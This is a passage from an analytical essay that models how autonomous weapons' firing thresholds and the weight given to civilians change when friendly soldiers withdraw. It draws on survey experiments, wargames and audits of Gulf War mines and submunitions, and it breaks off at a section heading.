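Withdrawing friendly soldiers also raises the chance that a figure is hostile. Suppose 100 people pass the crossroads, of whom 50 are hostile, 25 are friendly soldiers and 25 are civilians. Without the soldiers, two-thirds of the remaining 75 are hostile. Elkan gives a formula for updating a machine's estimates when the mix of cases changes. By this formula, if the camera cannot tell friendly soldiers from civilians, a figure previously rated 60 per cent likely to be hostile should now be rated 75 per cent. The robot now shoots at that figure, because 75 per cent is above the new threshold of 67 per cent. It would have held fire before, when the estimate was 60 per cent and the threshold was 80 per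 cent.

### What a better sensor is worth

A robot's threshold determines what it does with its evidence. How good that evidence is depends on its sensors and software. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, keeps the two apart. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) applies it to an AI model that assesses damaged buildings. The theory measures sensitivity, the ability to distinguish dangerous cases from others, as

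d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(A)

where H is the share of dangerous cases the model flags, A is its share of false alarms, and Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a distance on the bell curve. A robot that detects 84 per cent of enemies and wrongly flags 16 per cent of harmless people has a d′ of about 2. If its designers merely lower the threshold, it might catch 93 per cent and flag 31 per cent, and d′ would still be about 2.

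*FearCaut-Qwen* warns that a model can score better on a test with many dangerous buildings just by declaring danger more readily. A weapon tested mostly on real targets could look more accurate for the same reason.

The person supervising a weapon also has a threshold for classifying targets. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes a weapon whose software and operator each use their own threshold, and which fires only if the operator agrees with the software. After an army withdraws its soldiers, designers might revise the software's threshold while operators keep using the one they learned when comrades were in danger.

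How much should designers pay for a sensor that identifies everybody correctly? Let q be the chance, before any closer look, that a figure is hostile. Without the sensor, shooting at everybody has an expected loss of (1 − q)F per figure, and holding fire has one of qM. The designers would choose whichever is smaller. A perfect sensor removes that loss, so it is worth at most

the smaller of (1 − q)F and qM

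and an imperfect one is worth no more.

When friendly soldiers leave, M cannot rise, because r disappears. If w is at most 1, F cannot rise either, because each remaining harmless person counts for no more than a friend did. The value of the sensor therefore never rises for a given q. With q at 0.5, it falls from 0.075 to 0.05 at the crossroads and from 0.12 to 0.05 in the town. If the soldiers' departure raises q, the sensor's value per figure can rise, but its total value over everyone who remains cannot. Designers who weighted civilians above their own soldiers would be an exception, because F would rise for them.

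In the town, the threshold more than doubles and the sensor loses over half its value. The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to M because, as Elkan notes, multiplying every cost by the same number changes no decision. That ratio rises from 0.4 to 2. The sensor's value depends on how large the costs are, and both costs shrink.

With q at 0.5 and no closer look, the robot in the town shoots at every figure while soldiers are there and at none after they leave. Civilians are then much safer, but the army has less reason to pay to tell civilians apart from enemies. A researcher looking only at sensor spending would conclude that the army had become more careless. At the crossroads, both the threshold and the value of the sensor fall.

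This comparison leaves out the cost of looking. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) shows that a medical test is worth doing only between two probabilities of disease. Below the lower one, doctors should withhold treatment, and above the upper one they should treat without testing. The same reasoning applies to a robot that can wait and watch. If waiting costs k and always reveals who the figure is, it beats both shooting and holding fire when

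k/M < p < 1 − k/F

Suppose waiting in the town carries a penalty of 0.1 while soldiers are exposed and 0.01 once they have gone. Waiting is then worthwhile only when p is between 17 and 58 per cent with the soldiers there, and between 10 and 95 per cent without them. A new camera costs the same either way, so an army that withdraws its soldiers might buy fewer cameras and watch through them for longer.

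Designers can also avoid mistakes, without improving a machine's ability to recognise targets, by choosing where and when it operates. In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Articles of War, 2025), law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a drone that recognises 99 per cent of enemy armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. In an area with ten buses for every armoured vehicle, about half its detections would be buses. Trumbull suggests flying the drone at night, when buses are unlikely to be carrying children, and programming it to stay at least 500 feet from schools. It would then encounter fewer buses.

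### Weights that move and robots worth saving

The two cases assume that w stays at 0.2 after the soldiers leave, but a change in w could cancel either result. If w doubled to 0.4, the threshold at the crossroads would stay at 0.80. In the town, w would have to fall to 0.04 to bring the threshold back to 0.29.

An army's leaders can change how much civilians count without changing its machines. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished "civilian environment teams", which were meant to limit harm during operations. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that American forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since then, and that the reaction may bring part of the programme back. The deaths alone do not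 show that w fell, because the United States was also fighting a larger war.

Designers may also let a formula set the weights. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) scores a simulated weapon on "force protection" and "proportionality", and sets each one's weight by how much its scores vary between simulated situations. On invented data, two of the paper's formulas gave force protection a weight of about a half. A third, which compared the simulation with an expert's expectations, gave force protection a weight of 0.07 and reversed the ranking of the two scenarios tested.

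Deriving weights from variation has the awkward consequence, which Akay and colleagues state themselves, that casualties deserve less weight if they are high in every scenario, because they then vary little. Their force-protection score also stands for the military advantage of engaging, so it combines m and r. Designers who used such a score might not notice that r should drop to zero when the soldiers leave.

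M may not shrink to m either, because the robot itself is worth something. Opinio Juris' *The Ethically Ideal Autonomous Battlefield Robot as Ethically Ideal Human Soldier?* discusses whether a robot should put any value on its own survival at civilians' expense. Armies already risk soldiers to save vital equipment, so they could plausibly risk civilians for it too. If the danger to the robot adds 0.05 to M, the threshold in the town is 0.57 instead of 0.67. That danger would have to count for 0.4, four-fifths as much as the danger to the soldiers did, to bring the threshold back to 0.29. This seems unlikely for a cheap ground robot but less so for a rare and expensive one.

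In a conversation recounted in the same essay, the philosopher Michael Walzer rejected weighing soldiers' lives against civilians' except as part of military advantage. On that view, r belongs in the sum only to the extent that losing soldiers would weaken the army.

### Limits that costs cannot override

Some philosophers and lawyers hold that no military gain can justify shooting without a minimum level of confidence that the target is a combatant. In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) argues that soldiers may kill only people they reasonably believe to be combatants, and that harms matter only above that minimum. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replies that the minimum should be a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the target is more likely than not a combatant.

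Setting the floor at 0.5 raises the town's threshold with soldiers present from 0.29 to 0.5, so withdrawing them increases it by much less. At the crossroads, the threshold still falls from 0.80 to 0.67 when the soldiers leave. But if w is 0.01, it falls only to 0.5 instead of 0.09. A floor therefore matters most to civilians whom designers hardly value, once the soldiers who had been protecting them are gone.

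Haque also lets the required certainty vary with the danger. In an example that Schmitt and Schauss recount, a soldier sees three armed men. If they threaten nobody, the soldier needs the highest level of certainty before attacking. If they seem about to attack a similar number of soldiers or civilians, a lower level is enough, and if they threaten many more people, the minimum level is enough. Withdrawing soldiers removes one reason for accepting less certainty, but the men might still be about to attack civilians. The model has no term for that danger, and adding one would lower the threshold whether or not soldiers were present.

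Haque's requirements rise quickly because he thinks killing an innocent person is worse than letting one die. *Deontological Distinction in War* objects that this difference matters little, partly because soldiers owe special duties to their comrades. That reason does not apply when no comrades are in danger.

Not everyone accepts a fixed minimum. In *In dubious battle*, Lazar rejects a standard like "beyond a reasonable doubt" for killing in war. Schmitt and Schauss also prefer to weigh consequences, though they accept that mere speculation can never justify an attack.

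States have also kept some discretion. The British manual quoted by Schmitt and Schauss gives people the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial, and adds that this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or "preserve the military situation". When no troops are at risk, the first exception, which corresponds to r, lapses, but the second, which corresponds to m, remains. Modirzadeh (2025) describes lawyers preparing for large-scale war who want to read the law more narrowly, so that it constrains commanders less. If they succeed, the floor could drop just as armies come to depend on it more.

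### Who notices a mistake

The model also assumes that p is accurate. Designers check such estimates against the results of earlier attacks. Some of that information comes from soldiers on the ground, who may find, for example, that a man they shot was carrying a spade rather than a weapon.

Suppose the robots go in alone, only a third of their mistaken killings come to light, and the designers count everyone else the robots killed as hostile. Even if every victim had been a civilian, the records would show that two-thirds were enemies, which would meet the 0.67 threshold of the army's stricter rule.

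Real records of civilian harm have large gaps even where crews fly the aircraft. Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, finds that the American military has not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025. The Intercept reports that the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre scrapped a database of civilian-harm records, and that officials prevented its remaining staff from investigating the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. An army that uses robots can still learn of its errors by keeping their video and sending investigators afterwards, but without soldiers at the scene, somebody has to decide to do so.

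Soldiers can also improvise. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) describes combatants who have good evidence that a person is a civilian but do not believe it, perhaps because they suspect a rifle under a jacket. Some may wrongly conclude that the person is an enemy, while a careful soldier may look for more evidence. That soldier might call out, or ask a shopkeeper who the person is, even if the orders don't mention that step.

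A robot can wait and keep watching only if its designers provided for it or an operator steps in. In the town without soldiers, a robot that can only shoot or hold fire will shoot at a figure it rates 70 per cent likely to be hostile. If an operator can watch for another minute at a cost of 0.01, waiting is the better choice.

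## Experiments on how people weigh their own side against strangers

When an army withdraws its soldiers, its robots may become more or less ready to shoot, depending heavily on w, the weight their designers give a stranger's life relative to a friendly one. Researchers have asked thousands of people to make versions of this trade-off, though mostly members of the public rather than machine designers.

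### Soldiers against foreign civilians

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran. The United States could continue a ground invasion in which about 20,000 of its soldiers would die, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city and kill about 100,000 civilians. In a representative sample surveyed in 2015, 56 per cent preferred the nuclear attack. In a separate group, 67 per cent preferred a conventional air strike that would kill as many people. Sagan and Valentino restate these results in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later debate with critics. Stanford News (2017) quotes Sagan as saying that 60 per cent would approve of killing two million Iranian civilians to avoid an invasion in which 20,000 soldiers might die.

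If lives were all that mattered to them, people who chose the attack at five civilians per soldier valued an Iranian civilian at no more than a fifth of an American soldier. This upper limit is the w of 0.2 used in the examples of the crossroads and the town. Accepting a hundred civilians per soldier implies a w of 0.01 or less. But approving of a president's decision is easier than choosing it oneself, so the 60 per cent and the 56 per cent are not directly comparable. The story also gave people things to care about besides lives. Iran begins the war by sinking an American aircraft carrier, and respondents who wanted revenge would seem to value civilians less than they really do.

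Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated the experiment with variations and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Over 80 per cent of their respondents agreed that civilians should never be the object of attack, according to UMass Amherst, Carpenter's university. People whom the researchers first asked to think about law or ethics were much less likely to approve of the strike. The researchers asked one group what they would do as President, without giving them fixed options. Most rejected both the strike and the ground war, and preferred negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets (OpenGlobalRights, *Americans to Trump*).

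A designer who has to balance two terms in an objective is in much the same position as Sagan and Valentino's respondents, while one who may also add a constraint or propose a different machine faces something closer to the open question. The order of discussion may matter too. In a related paper, Carpenter and Montgomery found that people who had just considered the Iran scenario were more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal. A design team that discusses the trade-off before the rules could similarly come to think the rules allow more.

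### How the answer changes with the number of soldiers

For *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), researchers showed versions of the Iran story to 2,957 American adults in autumn 2024. They varied how many soldiers the ground war would kill and how many civilians the nuclear strike would kill. In most versions, the strike would prevent all further American deaths. The percentages here come from the paper's supplement and combine slight, moderate and strong preferences for a strike.

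| US deaths in the ground war | Chose a strike killing 100,000 | Civilians per soldier | Chose a strike killing 2 million | Civilians per soldier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 14% | – | 15% | – |
| 100 | 21% | 1,000 | 23% | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 26% | 100 | 25% | 2,000 |
| 8,000 | 36% | 12.5 | 32% | 250 |
| 20,000 | 46% | 5 | 36% | 100 |
| 40,000 | 50% | 2.5 | 36% | 50 |

In this later survey, 46 per cent of respondents supported Sagan and Valentino's original trade, killing 100,000 civilians to save 20,000 soldiers, down from 56 per cent in 2015. The later sample consisted of paid online volunteers, balanced by sex and party, so the drop does not necessarily mean that Americans changed their minds.

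If each person had a fixed weight w and cared only about lives, support would depend only on the number of civilians killed per soldier saved. But at 100 civilians per soldier, 26 per cent chose the strike when it saved 1,000 soldiers and 36 per cent when it saved 20,000. A fixed reluctance to use nuclear weapons could explain some of that gap, because it would matter less when the strike saved more soldiers. It cannot explain why, when the strike saved only 100 soldiers, killing twenty times as many civilians made no clear difference to support. Each percentage comes from about 200 people, so gaps of two or three points mean little. Still, anyone who would kill two million civilians to save 100 soldiers either gives those civilians almost no weight or has some other motive.

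This makes it hard for a designer to take w from a survey. A machine multiplies the same weight by the number of people it expects to harm, but these respondents were not that consistent. A weight estimated from one row of the table would give the wrong answer in another.

The version of the story in the top row is the closest to an operation with none of one's own people at risk. When the story didn't say the strike would save soldiers, 14 per cent of respondents still supported killing 100,000 civilians, compared with 46 per cent when 20,000 soldiers' lives depended on it. This fits the view that people protect strangers less when their own soldiers are in danger. However, the researchers added this version a month after the others, and it gave political tension and public opposition as the consequences of fighting on. Respondents could still have assumed that some soldiers would die.

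People also seem to value reducing their own side's deaths to zero. In another version, a strike that cut expected American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 got less support than one that cut them from 8,000 to zero, though both saved 8,000 soldiers. If planners think the same way, withdrawing the last few soldiers from an operation could change their judgement more than withdrawing the same number earlier.

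The researchers also scored people on eight attitudes they considered punitive, such as support for the death penalty. When 20,000 soldiers were at stake against 100,000 civilians, 13 per cent of the least punitive group and 64 per cent of the most punitive group chose the strike. This gap is wider than the one between scenarios that mentioned no soldiers and those that mentioned 20,000. An army could therefore change its robots' objectives more by changing who writes them than by withdrawing its infantry.

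### Less extreme choices

In *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, Dill and Schubiger (2021) described a war against an invented country to 3,000 Americans and asked them to choose between pairs of strategies with randomly varied consequences. Raising foreign civilian casualties from 3,000 to three million made people about 20 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy. Raising American military casualties from 200 to 20,000 had roughly the same effect. This implies that people gave about 150 foreign civilian casualties the same weight as one American military casualty, or a w of about 0.007. The estimate is rough because people may have reacted to where a number ranked among the options. Three million was the highest of four civilian figures, while 20,000 was the second highest of four military figures.

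The same people also chose between individual air attacks that put no American soldiers at risk. They were 31 percentage points less likely to choose an attack expected to kill 2,000 civilians than one expected to kill two or fewer. They were only 20 points more likely to choose an attack that was crucial to victory than one that was insignificant. They also preferred military targets to civilian ones. Dill and Schubiger conclude that people's attitudes resemble the requirements of international law when soldiers are not at risk, and follow the interests of their own side more closely when soldiers' lives are at stake.

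This may be the most useful survey result for the question of uncrewed operations, and it again favours the competitor hypothesis. But Dill and Schubiger compared judgements about single attacks with judgements about whole wars, and the number of civilians at risk differed by a factor of over a thousand. They did not randomly add or remove soldiers from the same attack.

Other surveys suggest that the public would put some soldiers at risk to protect strangers. *Not Just a War Theory* finds that most Americans would risk soldiers' deaths to prevent a larger number of collateral civilian deaths, though they still heavily favour their own troops. Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2023), in *Inconstant Care*, find that Israelis favour protecting soldiers over foreign civilians more than Americans or Britons do. They link the difference partly to whether people think soldiers have consented to the danger.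 If that is right, a country with conscripts has more to gain from sending robots than one with volunteers, and sending them may change how it weighs civilians against soldiers more.

*Weighing Lives in War* describes an experiment about a fictional operation in Afghanistan, in which Americans accepted collateral deaths more readily when the victims were foreign civilians than when they were American civilians. A designer with no soldiers to protect may therefore still give less weight to the lives of foreign civilians.

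Some of the discount may have little to do with sides. *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026) reports six studies of Israelis and Americans led by the psychologist Julia Elad-Strenger. Participants named the largest number of unintended civilian deaths they would accept in an attack on a military headquarters, which is close to writing a constraint. Right-leaning participants gave much higher numbers than left-leaning ones, even when they were neutral observers of a war between invented countries. In the last study, the researchers told participants either that their own political group opposed such deaths or that it accepted them. This changed what participants believed about the group but not the number they would accept.

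### Losing a machine instead of a crew

The public does not plan military operations, so Lin-Greenberg (*Wargame of Drones*, 2022) recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams. He ran the games at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in autumn 2017 (*Game of Drones*, 2019). Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional state, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard were killed.

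All three teams in the crewed group recommended military strikes, and none of the four drone teams did. Two of the three chose Katunian military facilities as targets, and the third planned to attack any forces that interfered with recovering the bodies. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes regardless of what they lost, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only 1 time in 35. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result comes from only seven conversations about one scenario.

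The teams that lost a drone joked about it, and one participant asked where to bury the survivors. The teams that lost a crew talked about resolve and about never leaving the dead behind, and an army colonel said the gloves were off. Money probably explains little of this difference. A crewed MC-12 costs $17 million and a Predator drone just over $4 million, but the teams that lost the MC-12 never mentioned its price.

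Participants in both groups mentioned the risk to strangers' lives. A fighter pilot on a drone team warned that air strikes carried a high risk of Katunian casualties. A team that had lost a crew decided against bombing the wreckage partly because that could kill civilians, and another chose to hit hangars to limit casualties. These teams still planned strikes. In the model, the crew's deaths seem to have raised M, the harm from not striking, rather than lowered w. The model fits only loosely, because M counted soldiers an enemy might still kill, and this crew was already dead. The teams wanted to deter further attacks and, to some extent, to retaliate.

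Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited air strike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so the effect does not depend entirely on somebody dying.

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone, a Navy aircraft worth $130 million. President Trump said that nobody had been in it and that a pilot "would have made a big, big difference". He wrote on Twitter that he had called off a retaliatory strike after a general told him it would kill 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead. In 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later,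 Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. These cases fit the wargame results, although the governments had many other reasons for what they did.

Military planners seem willing to accept the loss of an uncrewed machine without killing anyone in response. Engineers might therefore meet less resistance to a self-defence rule that has a robot retreat or be destroyed, rather than fire on a possible attacker, than to the same rule for a crewed vehicle. The rule could save fewer lives than expected, however, because players in another wargame Lin-Greenberg describes were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones, which would mean more incidents to respond to.

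McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, raise a problem for surveys in which drones make people more willing to use force. Leaders' choice of weapons depends on the conflict they are in, so a respondent who reads "drone" may picture a different sort of war. The researcher then measures the effects of the weapon and the imagined war together. Lin-Greenberg gave every team the same long briefing on the two countries, which should have limited this problem.

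### Passengers against pedestrians

Car buyers face a version of this trade-off in which they weigh their own lives against those of strangers. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys with 1,928 participants in the United States. In one, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

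The same people did not want to own such a car. Asked how likely they were to buy a driverless car, they typically answered 59 out of 100 if the government did not regulate the matter, and 21 if it required cars to sacrifice passengers for the greater number. As customers, they wanted cars that gave more weight to passengers than the cars they endorsed as citizens, and engineers at car companies hear mostly from customers.

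*The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by several of the same researchers, collected about 40 million choices from visitors to a website. The visitors strongly preferred saving more people to saving fewer, but had only a slight preference between pedestrians and passengers. They were judging other people's accidents and had no car to choose, so this did not replicate the buying result. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Huang, Greene and Bazerman asked some participants to imagine having an equal chance of being anyone involved in such an accident. Those participants were more likely to favour saving the larger number.

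Both results suggest that much of the bias towards passengers comes from expecting to be one. An empty car has no passenger to favour, so what its owner wants as a customer should move closer to their views as a citizen, apart from concern about the cost of damage. The surveys are poor evidence of whether companies design empty cars that way, because they asked about hypothetical accidents whose outcomes were certain, and no respondent spent money on a car.

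### Choosing the machine's behaviour in advance

Designers also differ from soldiers and drivers because they decide beforehand and let a machine act. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch studied this difference with 1,225 volunteers. Participants faced a dilemma in which a motorist could gain comfort at the expense of the shared environment. Some made each choice as if driving, and others programmed a car to choose for them. Those who programmed the car cooperated more. The researchers found that programming made the immediate selfish reward less prominent, so people thought more about the wider result.

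Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In their main task, participants saw a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the number themselves, and about 75 per cent were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow. When they only set a general goal for the machine, on a scale from accuracy to profit, 12 to 16 per cent were honest.

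Part of the difference comes from how the instructions are given. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has written down a lie, but someone who moves a dial towards profit can leave the lying to the machine. Setting the weights in an objective function is rather like moving that dial. Writing test cases and named categories is more like writing rules, and an engineer who must write "if a person is lying down, drive on" will find it harder to ignore what the machine is going to do.

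Vagueness cannot be the whole explanation, because people were less honest even when they set explicit rules than when they acted for themselves, while programming made de Melo's participants more cooperative. The incentives also differed. In the driving dilemma, everyone, including the programmer, does better if everyone cooperates, so thinking ahead gives a selfish person a reason to cooperate. Honesty about a die roll earns nothing, so thinking ahead gives a selfish person no reason to be honest.

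Third parties are usually in the same position as whoever pays for the false die rolls, since their safety brings the designer little in return. The die-roll experiment is therefore the better guide to how designers might treat them. But the false rolls took only small sums from a research budget, and many people who would cheat a university out of a little money would not risk running over a stranger.

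### An experiment with the people who write specifications

None of these researchers asked professional designers to write a machine's specification while varying whether people from the designers' own side were present. Lin-Greenberg came closest to varying the people at risk, but his participants were responding to an attack. Köbis and colleagues had people instruct machines, but the tasks didn't involve anyone from the participants' own side.

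A direct test would be fairly simple to set up. Researchers could give engineers who write requirements for ground robots the same machine, village and task, and tell half of them that friendly infantry would walk beside the robot. Both groups would need the same account of the war, for the reason McDonald and Walsh give. The researchers would then compare the thresholds the engineers set, which kinds of people besides friendly ones they told the robot to distinguish, how much money they set aside for checking, and what they had the robot do in unclear cases.

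The experiment would be worth running twice, first with the soldiers mixed in among the villagers and then with the soldiers under fire outside the village. According to the model, removing the soldiers should lower the threshold in the first version and raise it in the second, provided that the engineers value villagers less than soldiers but still give them more than negligible value.

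## Mines, submunitions and the protection civilians gain from nearby friendly troops

Nobody has run that experiment, but American commanders faced something like its first version in the 1991 Gulf War, when they had to decide whether to scatter mines over ground their own soldiers might soon cross. A mine treats those soldiers exactly as it treats a farmer, so the shield hypothesis ought to do well here. As an argument it has four premises:

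1. The weapon cannot tell a friend from a civilian.
2. Designers or commanders restrain it to protect their friends.
3. The restraint protects civilians too.
4. Nobody would pay for the restraint to protect civilians alone.

If an army limits its use of mines and submunitions only to protect its own soldiers, it has no reason to keep those limits in an area where it stops sending soldiers, and civilians there lose the protection the limits gave them.

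Unlike the robot at the crossroads, which had a camera and a decision threshold, a mine has at most a crude sensor. A magnetic fuze can distinguish a tank from a person on foot, but not an enemy tank from a friendly one. People can therefore control a mine only through where they lay it, how long it stays live and how reliably it shuts down.

### Timers, batteries and the ground ahead

According to *Military Operations* (2002), a General Accounting Office audit written for a member of Congress, American forces had two kinds of mine in 1991. Soldiers lay the older kind by hand, and it stays live for years unless somebody disarms it or sets it off. Aircraft and artillery scatter the newer kind, which destroys itself after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, depending on the setting. If it fails to do so, its battery should run down within 120 days and leave it inert.

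The Defense Department put the reliability of the self-destruct mechanism at 99.99 per cent. At that rate, about 12 mines in 118,000 would fail to self-destruct at the set time, and practically all of those should then become inert as their batteries run down.

A self-destruct timer lets an army mine a road today and use it next week. Suppose troops will advance along the road in three days and villagers will return in ten. The commander has to set the timer to 4 or 48 hours, so the road is safe by the time the villagers return. If no troops are coming, the commander can choose 15 days to delay the enemy longer, and the mines will still be live when the villagers return. The timer protects the villagers only to the extent that the army's own schedule requires a short setting.

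American forces took more than 2.2 million mines to the Gulf and reported using about 118,000, all of them self-destructing. They had also brought more than 240,000 hand-laid mines, which their rules allowed them to use, but reported laying none. Aircraft dropped 116,770 of the mines used, over 99 per cent of the total. Jets cannot drop hand-laid mines, so the exclusive use of self-destructing mines may have resulted from the choice of aircraft rather than from restraint.

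Better evidence comes from Defense Department after-action reports, collected by GAO, which show that some commanders were reluctant to use mines on ground that American or allied forces might have to cross. They feared killing friendly troops and losing freedom of movement. They also considered the hand-laid mines obsolete. Scattered munitions had failed more often than expected, and units had not always recorded or marked where the hazards were.

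Only people living on those routes gained from that reluctance. American doctrine included "interdiction" minefields, which an army lays in enemy-held areas to cut supply lines, and in 1991 aircraft dropped mines on suspected Scud missile transporters, among other targets. If most mines fell where American troops did not expect to go, that would fit both the shield hypothesis and an army that never thought about fratricide, because an attacker has little use for a minefield in its own path. The evidence favouring the shield hypothesis is the commanders' stated reasons.

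### The Defense Department's objections

The Department of Defense disputed a draft of the audit in a letter signed by Marshall Billingslea, a senior official. The services attributed 81 of the war's 1,364 American casualties to mines, none of which were known to be American. They could not establish which type of mine or unexploded ordnance had caused 142 casualties, some of them also among the 81, and the auditors wrote that American mines might have caused some of the 142. Billingslea replied that no evidence supported this, and that one could as easily suppose that unexploded ordnance had caused some of the casualties attributed to mines.

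He also objected to the auditors' use of figures from a contractor that had cleared part of the Kuwaiti battlefield. The contractor reported finding 746 duds of one artillery-fired antitank mine, but American forces had fired only 432 of those mines. The auditors answered that almost all their other data came from the military services, and that the department had offered no figures to rebut the contractor's main finding that there were a very large number of American duds.

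Billingslea makes a good point about the 746 duds. Either the contractor misidentified some of them or the firing records are incomplete. The records may be incomplete, because the Army found no confirmed use of mines but could not say whether it had laid two minefields. In either case, a failure rate calculated from these numbers would be unreliable.

The dispute has little bearing on why commanders held back. A commander who fears that mines will kill American soldiers has a reason not to lay mines on a route, even if mines have never killed any. In his letter, Billingslea did not object to the auditors' account of those fears.

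### Bomblets that failed to explode

The evidence that American weapons killed American soldiers is much stronger for submunitions, the small bombs that a shell, rocket or larger bomb releases over a target. Those that fail to explode lie on the ground like mines without timers. Each additional percentage point in the dud rate leaves another 100 unexploded submunitions for every 10,000 released.

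GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) reports that American submunitions killed at least 25 American military personnel in the war and injured many others. The Army blamed 16 of the deaths on improper handling. Some soldiers had picked up duds as souvenirs. The Army had repeatedly warned its troops about unexploded submunitions but had not trained them to recognise one. GAO considered the Army's use of these weapons reasonable, but found that the Army's failure to consider the duds had increased the danger to friendly troops.

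The Army then set out to lower the dud rate and make soldiers more aware of the danger. Later Defense Department reports also called for self-destruct mechanisms in submunitions, but the Army decided not to modify the ones it already had.

In terms of the parcel company's sum, the deaths of 25 soldiers made H_own large, but the Army still did not pay to alter its existing stock. It may have thought the cost too high, or expected training to protect soldiers more cheaply. Training soldiers does not protect a child who finds a bomblet after the troops have left.

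### Who the measures were for

The two audits record these reasons for the main measures. The right-hand column shows what each measure would do for a farmer living on the same ground.

| Measure | Recorded reason | What the farmer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Not mining routes that troops might use | Fratricide, mobility | Safety on those routes |
| Replacing mines that have no timer | Fratricide, mobility | Safety once the timer runs out |
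| Lower dud rates, self-destructing bomblets | Friendly casualties, mobility | Fewer live bomblets |
| Recording and marking hazards | Fratricide, mobility | A warning, if the marks last and the farmer understands them |
| Making soldiers more aware of duds | Friendly casualties | Nothing |

The two audits show that troop safety and mobility mattered to the military. They contain little about civilians, but this is only weak evidence that the military was unconcerned about civilian harm. The 1993 audit was about American casualties, and the 2002 audit excluded humanitarian problems after the war, apart from a remark that hand-laid mines can hurt civilians long after the fighting.

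They also give no way to separate concern for soldiers' safety from the need for mobility, which matters a great deal for uncrewed operations. A mine stops a ground robot as surely as it stops a tank. An army that replaces its infantry with ground robots no longer has to fear killing its own soldiers, but it still needs a clear route and may avoid mining it for that reason. An army that attacks only from the air has no soldiers on the ground to protect and no route to keep clear.

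International law also protects civilians. In 1996, governments amended the protocol on mines, largely because of the harm mines did to civilians. For states bound by it, at least 90 percent of the antipersonnel mines they scatter must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. American mines already met that standard, according to the Defense Department's figures. But the rule applies whether or not an army's soldiers will cross the minefield, so self-destruction is required even where it doesn't help the army move.

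CNA (2018), a study by a research organisation that works for the US Navy, describes another measure taken for civilians' sake. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan changed its planning to reduce civilian casualties, for example by using surveillance to learn what ordinary civilian activity looked like in a place before acting there. The available data suggest that civilian casualties fell without apparent harm to the missions. This contradicts the premise that nobody makes an effort solely to protect civilians. However, the force had soldiers on the ground throughout, so the case cannot show whether such efforts continue after soldiers withdraw.

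### Weapons that recognise only friends

The main objection to the incidental-protection argument is that many modern weapons can tell a friend from a civilian. An air-defence battery sends a coded radio signal to an approaching aircraft, and if a friendly aircraft's transponder sends back the right reply, the battery holds its fire. Armies call this identification friend or foe, but the name is misleading because the system identifies only friends. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, a friend with a broken transponder, or an aircraft from neither side that never had one.

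CNA counts air defence among the settings where civilians are rare or easy to identify. Airliners carry civil transponders that military radars can read, whereas a villager on foot has no equivalent.

If the transponders are perfect, f in the model is zero, and civilians lose no further protection when the soldiers leave. They lost their incidental protection earlier, when the army fitted the transponders, even though its soldiers were still nearby. A researcher who compared the army's rules just before and just after the withdrawal would miss that earlier loss.

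The protection civilians gain depends largely on how the weapon treats people who do not answer its identification signal. If it fires at anything that does not answer, it protects only people with working transponders. Requiring it to identify a target as hostile before firing also protects civilians, as well as friendly troops whose transponders have failed.

Friend identification can remain useful after the soldiers have gone, because machines still need protection from each other. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Delta, Ukrainian battlefield software that identifies friends and foes and tracks whose drone is where. Civilians send intelligence to Delta through chatbots, but supplying intelligence is different from being identified as people to avoid.

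### When identification fails

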